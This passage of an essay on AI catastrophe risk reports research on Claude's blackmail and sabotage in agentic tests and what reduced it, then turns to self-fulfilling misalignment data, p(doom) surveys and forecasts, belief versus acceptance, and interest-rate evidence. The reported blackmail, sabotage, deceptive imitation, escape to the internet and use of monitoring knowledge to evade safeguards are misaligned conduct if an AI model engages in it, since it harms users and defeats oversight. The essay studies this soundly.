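- The conduct had spread from other parts of post-training, such as training in skills.
- Post-training had left a gap. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when Claude had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

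They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Better safety examples reduced the misconduct, and so did documents that changed the model's expectations about AI, even with no other change to its training. Further training by reward did not undo these gains. But that training was aimed at harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about whether training in other skills had contributed to the misconduct.

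A test that varied the AI's name also supported their conclusion. In a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the story was named "Claude", and considerably more often when that AI had a randomly chosen name. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but that training seems to have applied less to an AI with another name.

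The team then tried to change the model's expectations by training it on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary but difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether these details mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

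Chats in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked even better. A small set of them cut misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Examples of the model refusing to misbehave in situations very like the tests cut misconduct only to 15%, unless the refusals also explained the model's ethical reasons.

### Did science fiction cause it?

Both experiments show that text about AI can shift how a model behaves, but neither shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* describes science fiction only as the "most likely" source of the model's expectations. On X, Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include news and safety research as well as fiction. The headline on Leistner's article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s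 blackmail attempts*, presented this belief about internet text as a finding about stories, though Leistner was more careful in the article itself.

The good stories worked, but this does not show that hostile stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. The advice chats worked even better, yet having read too little advice is not a plausible reason for Claude to have blackmailed Kyle. Neither team ran the more direct test, which would remove only the fiction about AI from a model's pretraining text and leave the research and news in place.

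Claude may not have needed stories about AI to learn blackmail, since novels and news reports also describe people doing it. The scenario was also unusually dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the point of the exercise was to have "visceral" results to describe to policymakers. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, part of the 65% may reflect how thrillers usually continue.

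A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made a more basic objection. Fictional AIs often resist shutdown because staying on helps them achieve their goals, an example of instrumental convergence, and a capable real system might come to resist it for the same reason without reading any fiction. The four models in the earlier experiment chose equally tempting options at very different rates, so an action's usefulness did not by itself determine whether they chose it. But models that small can barely plan, and the objection is about systems that plan well.

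Faulty rewards, like those that OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in, are another cause that has nothing to do with stories.

The gaps that Kutasov and colleagues described remain. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. What a model falls back on outside those contexts therefore matters more. Poor generalization is also a reason to be cautious about the good stories, which Anthropic has tested in only a limited range of situations.

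### Predictions that change their own chances

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes more likely to come true because people make it. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by leading customers to withdraw their money. Predictions of hostile AI could also be self-fulfilling if models learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

Such predictions can also come true by changing what people do. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests that an essay called *Situational Awareness* may have fed the race to build AI that it described. The post also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could fulfil itself by persuading people who might have prevented a disaster that trying was pointless. A company racing its rivals may have a similar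 excuse for spending less on safety.

But a warning can also make the predicted event less likely, and Anthropic's research has had both effects. Claude 4 seems to have learned to imitate a deceptive AI from transcripts the company published. Anthropic also changed its safety training in response to its blackmail tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero on them.

A practitioner's credence in a catastrophe probably has little effect on AI behavior through training text. In the experiment with four models, about 5.5 billion tokens of extra text about misaligned AI, equivalent to 1.8 million essays of 3,000 tokens each, moved one score by six points and left the other unchanged. Larger models might respond differently, but they train on trillions of tokens, so any one essay is a much smaller share of their training text.

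### Should people write differently?

One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* argued that anyone who discusses misaligned AI online has a responsibility to stop companies from collecting what they write for training. Another doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. Both Turner's critics and Turner's supporters could misuse the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment as what one comment called a "rhetorical cudgel", by telling people who warn about AI that their warnings are the real problem.

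Self-censorship would do harm, because engineers cannot fix a fault that nobody describes, and officials cannot write rules about it. It also would not remove the stories and papers already online. AI companies are much better placed to act, because they choose what their models are trained on and can add text about well-behaved AI. In the experiment with four models, adding such text lowered average scores on tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Adding it only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding it throughout.

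Filtering out everything about hostile AI looks like a poor use of effort by comparison, and it cannot catch text that looks harmless. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on innocent facts about a person, such as a favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

There is a better case for filtering out technical details of how researchers monitor and test AI systems. A model that has read them may recognise when someone is watching it, or know how to get round a safeguard. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to defeat safeguards, and so would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

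The safety researcher from the earlier example can therefore publish a frank account of a model that deceived its testers, and ask AI companies to keep the full transcripts and monitoring details out of their training data. If the medication program gives the purchased model a new name, the hospital engineer should test it under that name, because Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when it was no longer called Claude.

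## How far can estimates of the probability of catastrophe be trusted?

Practitioners who ignore AI catastrophe often say it is too unlikely. Estimates of its probability from surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews range from far below 1% to more than 50%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked.

### The newest estimates

One of the newest sets of estimates comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years.

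The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest of these figures is 125 times the smallest, although the same experts were estimating the chance of the same death toll. They considered a smaller disaster far more likely. Their median estimate was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%.

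The word "catastrophic" can also cover much less than mass death. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts gave each of 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, and a severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

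The usual reference for the probability of existential catastrophe is still a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no time limit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so a person who expects AI systems to run the world while people live on in comfort might answer 50% to this question and 1% to the question about mass death.

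Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey included a narrower question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. Any such outcome would count under the general question too, so answers to the narrower one should have been lower, but they were higher, much as in the conjunction fallacy.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The adapted question also asked about "unimpeded" advances, which respondents may have taken to mean that nobody would try to prevent the harm.

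Asking a chatbot for the probability does not make the estimate more reliable. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' had, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, so a practitioner who treats their answers as further evidence is counting the same polls twice.

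Figures from individual researchers are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he considers the current risks low, and his figure assumes that proper safeguards are missing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, quotes two more estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gave a 20% probability in 2023 that it "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei gave 10–25% to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Hubinger's number may be the most alarming of the three, because it is about everyone dying within ten years, while Bengio's and Amodei's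 could include disasters that most people survive. An estimate of 10% or 20% is different from a prediction that AI will soon kill everyone, which is the kind of claim Klainerman (2026) calls irresponsible in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

### Experts against superforecasters

The most thorough attempt to resolve such disagreements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their estimates.

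Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the winner, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The table shows median forecasts for AI from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. "Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
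|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. According to the tournament's report, few people changed their minds, even though participants were offered money for persuading others.

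In the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried participants put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from different views of the world that extended well beyond AI.

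A follow-up questionnaire after the tournament provides some evidence that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do once it existed, rather than when it would arrive. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under this assumption, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it.

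In reciprocal scoring, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, which seemed to favour the sceptics. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may only reflect familiarity with each other's views.

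Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

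This is some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, but it does not show that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Most importantly, people's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

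### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard all estimates of these probabilities. They say that a forecaster needs past cases, a theory or a track record to convince a sceptic, and that none of these is good enough for AI extinction.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Such a set of similar past cases is called a reference class, and there is no good one for human extinction from AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

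Theory can sometimes help people estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often an impact would be large enough to cause a global catastrophe. But asteroids are a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on inventions that people have not yet made and on what governments do about them, and no accepted theory covers either.

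That leaves personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor show that we cannot use track records, a common reason to trust someone's judgment, to find out who is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. They score the forecasts using two common measures, the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened) and the Brier score (the squared error of the forecast).

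The cautious forecaster never gives a probability below ε, here 0.01. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasts differ for only a fraction ε of events. On those events, the cautious forecaster's logarithmic score is worse by about ε on average, so the average difference over all events is about ε². Luck makes the average score over N events vary by about √(0.1/N). The difference is visible only when this variation is much smaller than ε², which requires around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts. With the Brier score, the average difference is about ε³, so around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, forecasts are needed.

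Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score adds an incentive to overestimate, since a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas exaggerating a tiny risk barely worsens the score.

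Their conclusion applies to public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, but a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster's guess does not provide one. The argument therefore matters more to the government official from the earlier examples than to the hospital engineer or the safety researcher.

The unreliability of forecasts also counts against confident low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a commenter asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable. They leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who call for restrictions must justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for making laws, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Marcus similarly argues in *p(doom)*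 that a risk we can't estimate well could still kill us.

### Why state a number at all?

Forecasters who defend these estimates reply that people cannot avoid making them. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. An official who writes no rule about escaped AI models because nobody knows the odds has still made a choice, which is sensible only if the risk is low enough.

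Vague words can also hide disagreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would call someone an optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousandth of that, use the story to show how differently people interpret the same number. But we know that they and Khan mean such different things by "optimist" only because she gave a number.

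Numbers can also help people work out what they disagree about. Suppose the engineer's p(doom) is 0.001 and the safety researcher's is 0.1. They may never see an event that settles who is closer. But they could each estimate the probability that, within two years, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a month before anyone stops it. If the engineer says 0.02 and the researcher says 0.4, then the event happening would be evidence favouring the researcher's picture of AI by a factor of 20 (0.4/0.02). If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the engineer's picture by a factor of about 1.6 (0.98/0.6).

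Pooling stated forecasts can also improve them. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median was much more accurate than a typical member's forecast. But if nearly everyone has the same bias, the median will have it too, and nobody has shown that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction. The defenders are right that people should state their numbers, but that gives little reason to rely on those numbers.

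The premise that a catastrophe is unlikely holds only in a weak sense. Most of the surveys suggest that an existential catastrophe is less likely than not. Calling it too unlikely to consider is a much stronger claim, because no known method can distinguish a 1% risk of this kind from a risk of one in a million. When an argument produces a tiny probability, the chance that the argument contains an error may be larger than that probability.

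### Forecasts of powerful AI are a separate matter

Many of the forecasts that changed most in 2026 were about when AI will reach certain abilities. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes such forecasts regularly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

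Then their forecasts changed suddenly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors.

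Other forecasters expect powerful AI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The survey used a more demanding milestone, an affordable commercial system that outperformed most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate. But even its short-term forecasts may have been too low. The panel's medians for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

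An earlier date for powerful AI changes the estimate of catastrophe only by changing the probability of rapid progress. The experts put the probability of mass death by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. Assuming for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, a practitioner who gives rapid progress a probability of 0.2 gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the November update persuades the practitioner to raise that 0.2 to 0.8, the estimate becomes 8.4%.

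The update provides much less evidence about the 10%, which depends on how dangerous such systems would be and how well people could control them. That figure might rise if faster progress left less time to prepare. Klainerman doubts that AI will soon sustain its own improvement, because improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from building a process that needs no direction. METR's estimate does not refute this, since people at Anthropic still direct the work. Someone who agrees with Klainerman can think rapid progress is unlikely and still accept that it would be dangerous.

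### How precise does the estimate need to be?

A decision rarely requires an exact probability. In advice that accompanies Marcus's essay, Aryeh Englander, a graduate student who was writing a dissertation on such estimates, suggests first working out the probability at which you would choose differently, then gathering the plausible estimates. If they all fall on one side of that threshold, you can stop, because a better estimate would not change your decision. If they fall on both sides, Englander suggests considering whether more research would be worthwhile.

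In the simplest case, an act costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the disaster happened. If the disaster has probability p, the expected benefit is p × L, so the act is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose the official is considering a rule that would require AI companies to keep records that would help investigators after an incident, at a cost to the companies of $50 million over five years. If a disaster did $100 billion of damage in that time, the official thinks the records would help people stop it sooner and save 1% of that, or $1 billion. The rule is then worth its cost if the probability of such a disaster is above $50 million divided by $1 billion, or 5%. The experts in the Delphi study gave 21.5% for a disaster on roughly this scale from dangerous capabilities. If the official distrusted that estimate and divided it by four, the result would be about 5.4%, which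 would still be a reason to adopt the rule.

A second proposal would cost $5 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage, so its threshold is a probability of 0.1. Plausible estimates fall both above and below that, so the dispute about forecasts affects this decision. The official could pay for better evidence, look for a cheaper rule, or use one of the methods that don't require probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A rule is more likely to meet both conditions if it costs little relative to its benefits.

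People can agree on a choice while disagreeing about the probability. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

The probability used in a decision threshold also has to be the probability of disaster if you do not act. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is unclear how a p(doom) accounts for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was confident that a mission would divert it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible idea.

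Some choices have no such threshold. The hospital engineer's two days of extra checks prevent wrong doses, and they are worth the same whether p(doom) is 0.001 or 0.5. The safety researcher deciding whether to halt a test after a model has reached the open internet may have a threshold so low that almost any estimate exceeds it, since stopping would lose a few days and could prevent a serious break-in. In both cases L is only the loss that the act itself would prevent. If an act would prevent nothing, no probability of catastrophe would justify the time or money spent on it.

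## Is a belief about AI catastrophe a forecast or a commitment?

Surveys treat a person's p(doom) as an estimate, but someone who says "I think AI may destroy us" may instead be stating an assumption they plan by, declaring support for a cause, or showing which side they are on.

### One sentence, four speakers

Suppose four people say that sentence in the same week.

A forecaster who says there is an 8% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is stating a credence of 0.08. Philosophers often define credence through betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most $0.75 for a bet that pays $1 if it is. Only evidence should change that credence.

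The safety researcher from the earlier examples says the sentence while planning a test of an unreleased model. Here it expresses acceptance, which means taking a claim as a premise for planning, whether or not one believes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who thinks a client is guilty but accepts the client's innocence while arguing the case. People can choose what to accept, and they can limit it to one setting, so the lawyer need not accept the client's innocence outside work. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make this reasonable. He also gives an example of belief without acceptance, in which someone is quite sure that a ladder is stable but still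 checks it before climbing because a fall would be so bad. Likewise, the researcher may give a probability of only 0.01 to the model trying to escape and still secure the test as if it will.

A campaigner who left a good job to work for an AI treaty expresses a belief in AI catastrophe to explain that commitment. Evidence matters to a commitment, but so do promises, colleagues and the value of the goal. If the campaigner's credence in catastrophe fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the campaign might still be worth the effort.

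The last speaker is a student who has just joined a club of people worried about AI, where everyone says such things. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen separates "mundane" beliefs, such as where the light switch is, from "groupish" ones. A mundane belief guides action well when it is true, while a groupish belief works well if it shows that the person belongs to the group, whether or not it is true.

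Most people who talk about AI catastrophe express both a forecast and a commitment. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. He also says that this is not inevitable and that he does everything he can to stop it. Someone could share his forecast without sharing his commitment to preventing the catastrophe, or the reverse.

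### Clifford's ship and James's train

The mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence", which would rule out letting the importance of a question decide what someone believes about it. His example is a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that it is seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of his doubts and watches the ship leave with a clear conscience. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he got that belief "by stifling his doubts". In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived.

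William James, an American philosopher and psychologist, replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1897). He thought that people have two aims, to gain truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cared only about the second. Someone who waits for proof avoids one mistake but may miss a truth that matters. James therefore allowed people's hopes and needs to settle a belief when evidence cannot settle the question, both answers are real possibilities for the person, the stakes are high, and the person cannot avoid choosing. He added that believing something can sometimes help make it true. In his example, a few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else resists. If each believed that the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would even try to rob trains.

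The probability of an AI catastrophe seems to meet most of James's conditions, since the stakes are enormous and no known method can settle it. But nobody has to choose between believing and disbelieving in the catastrophe, because a person can have a credence of 0.1 or 0.4. The unavoidable choices are about action, such as whether a government official issues a rule this year. James's permission to believe also applies equally to the fearful and the hopeful, so it cannot settle a disagreement between them. And each passenger in James's train example could stand up with a credence of 0.5 that the others will follow, without being certain of them.

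This suggests a middle position, which is to accept whatever premise the action requires but base one's credence on the evidence. In *Reasons for Belief in Context*, Bradley (2023) allows both evidential and practical reasons for belief, depending on the goal. Only evidence counts if the goal is to believe what is true, but practical reasons count as well if the goal is to get the best result.

Clifford had already rejected the idea of judging the action and leaving the belief alone. He thought that nobody with a strong belief about a question, or even a wish to hold one, could investigate it fairly. Soter's account of acceptance supports him in part. To accept something you don't believe, you have to notice each place where your real belief would guide you, block it, and reason from the accepted premise instead. Soter argues that people can do this with the same mental processes they use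 to control their reactions to emotions. But it takes continued effort, and a tired or distracted person may slip back into relying on the belief. Acceptance is easier within narrow limits. Accepting that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch today is much easier than deciding, as a parent, to accept everything a dishonest child says.

The safety researcher can keep the premise narrow by writing it into the test plan alongside their credence: "For this test, I assume the model will try to escape. I think there is a 1% chance that it will." The researcher then drops the premise when the test ends, and changes the credence only because of what the model did, not because they spent three months behaving as though it were dangerous.

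### Three questions to ask a speaker

Helton notes in *The Revisability View of Belief* that philosophers widely think a state of mind must respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. We can therefore ask anyone who says that AI may destroy us what would change their mind, and by how much. We can also ask whether they would bet on that claim and whether they have arranged their own life around it. The four speakers would probably give different answers.

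| Speaker | What would change your mind? | Would you bet? | Do you live by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Names evidence in both directions | Yes, at odds that match 0.08 | Where it affects a decision |
| Safety researcher | Nothing, until the test is over | Not at odds that match the premise | Only at work |
| Campaigner | Names some evidence, but might carry on anyway | Perhaps | Yes |
| Student | Repeats what the club says | Reluctantly | Mostly where the club can see |

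Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave an answer like the forecaster's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", and that he says most people could then die. Evidence of more robust alignment should lower his estimate, and a listener can check whether it does.

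Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the person who expects extinction has to get the money first and repay it only if the world survives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If that person can borrow $10 without interest, the expected repayment is only $5, and borrowing stays attractive until the lender wants $20 back.

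The test is much weaker over longer periods. Suppose someone gives extinction within ten years a probability of 0.5. For them, taking $1,000 now and promising to repay $2,000 in ten years is a fair bet, equivalent to borrowing at about 7.2% interest a year. Many personal loans have higher rates, so a person could sincerely hold this belief and still have no reason to borrow.

### Who has stopped saving?

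Soares has not paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, for about ten years. That fits what he says he believes, but others have done the same for different reasons. In 2023, Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* reported that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks was not putting money into his 401(k) either. He thought a catastrophe he might survive, such as an armed conflict involving AI, was likely enough that he wanted his money within reach. Elon Musk foresees machines producing so much so cheaply that people will need far less money, and *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (Varghese, 2026) considers whether that is a reason to save less. Someone who stops saving for retirement could therefore be expecting extinction, disaster or abundance.

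Some people who take the danger seriously keep saving for retirement. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put the question to readers of the forum LessWrong in November. Neither of the two who replied thought it wise to stop. One said that a person with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

Acting sincerely on a forecast also does not make it true. Nielsen (2026), in *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*, quotes Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s. Ellsberg and his colleague Alain Enthoven both declined RAND's generous retirement plan because neither thought he would live to collect. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92, having given up a pension because of a war that never came. That doesn't show the danger was imaginary, since a war with a probability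 of 0.3 would usually not happen.

Where researchers have measured this, people who expect to die sooner tend to invest less in the future. Chow and colleagues collected several examples. After a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. During the Cold War, people saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely, though Chow and colleagues think these studies have severe limitations.

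But a diagnosis is personal and usually certain, and people often ignore risks they fully believe are real. Smokers know that smoking kills, and many people who expect to grow old save almost nothing. People may also fail to act on a belief for reasons other than doubt. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, a researcher named Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He said that companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Someone who judged the developers only by their conduct would conclude that they did not believe this.

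Goedecke describes a cruder version of this inference, in which anyone who really believed in the danger would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. That does not follow, because a person can be sure of a danger and also think that violence is wrong and would make things worse. People's conduct also depends on their values and options, so it is weak evidence of how likely they think the danger is.

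### What would interest rates look like?

If many investors expected doom, their conduct might show up in prices even though one person's savings reveal so little. Chow and colleagues made this argument in January 2023 about real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. They start from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. The growth rate of the economy is g, and σ measures how much people want to spend similar amounts from year to year. If people expect extinction, ρ rises, because they don't expect to be alive to spend their savings. If they expect AI to make them rich, g rises, and they have less reason to save now. In both cases people lend less, and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to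 30% would lift the real rate from 3% to 31%.

Chow and colleagues put forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, into a fuller model. They assumed a 2% yearly probability that it would arrive, rising later to 4%, and a 15% chance that it would be misaligned and cause extinction. The model's 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. Christiano had written that he was making such a bet against 30-year government bonds.

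Even if the argument works, it reveals little about catastrophe in particular. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% raised the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so a high rate could mean that investors expected AI to go extremely well. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that if a misaligned AI killed everyone overnight, the market would never correct its mistake and nobody would profit from having foreseen it.

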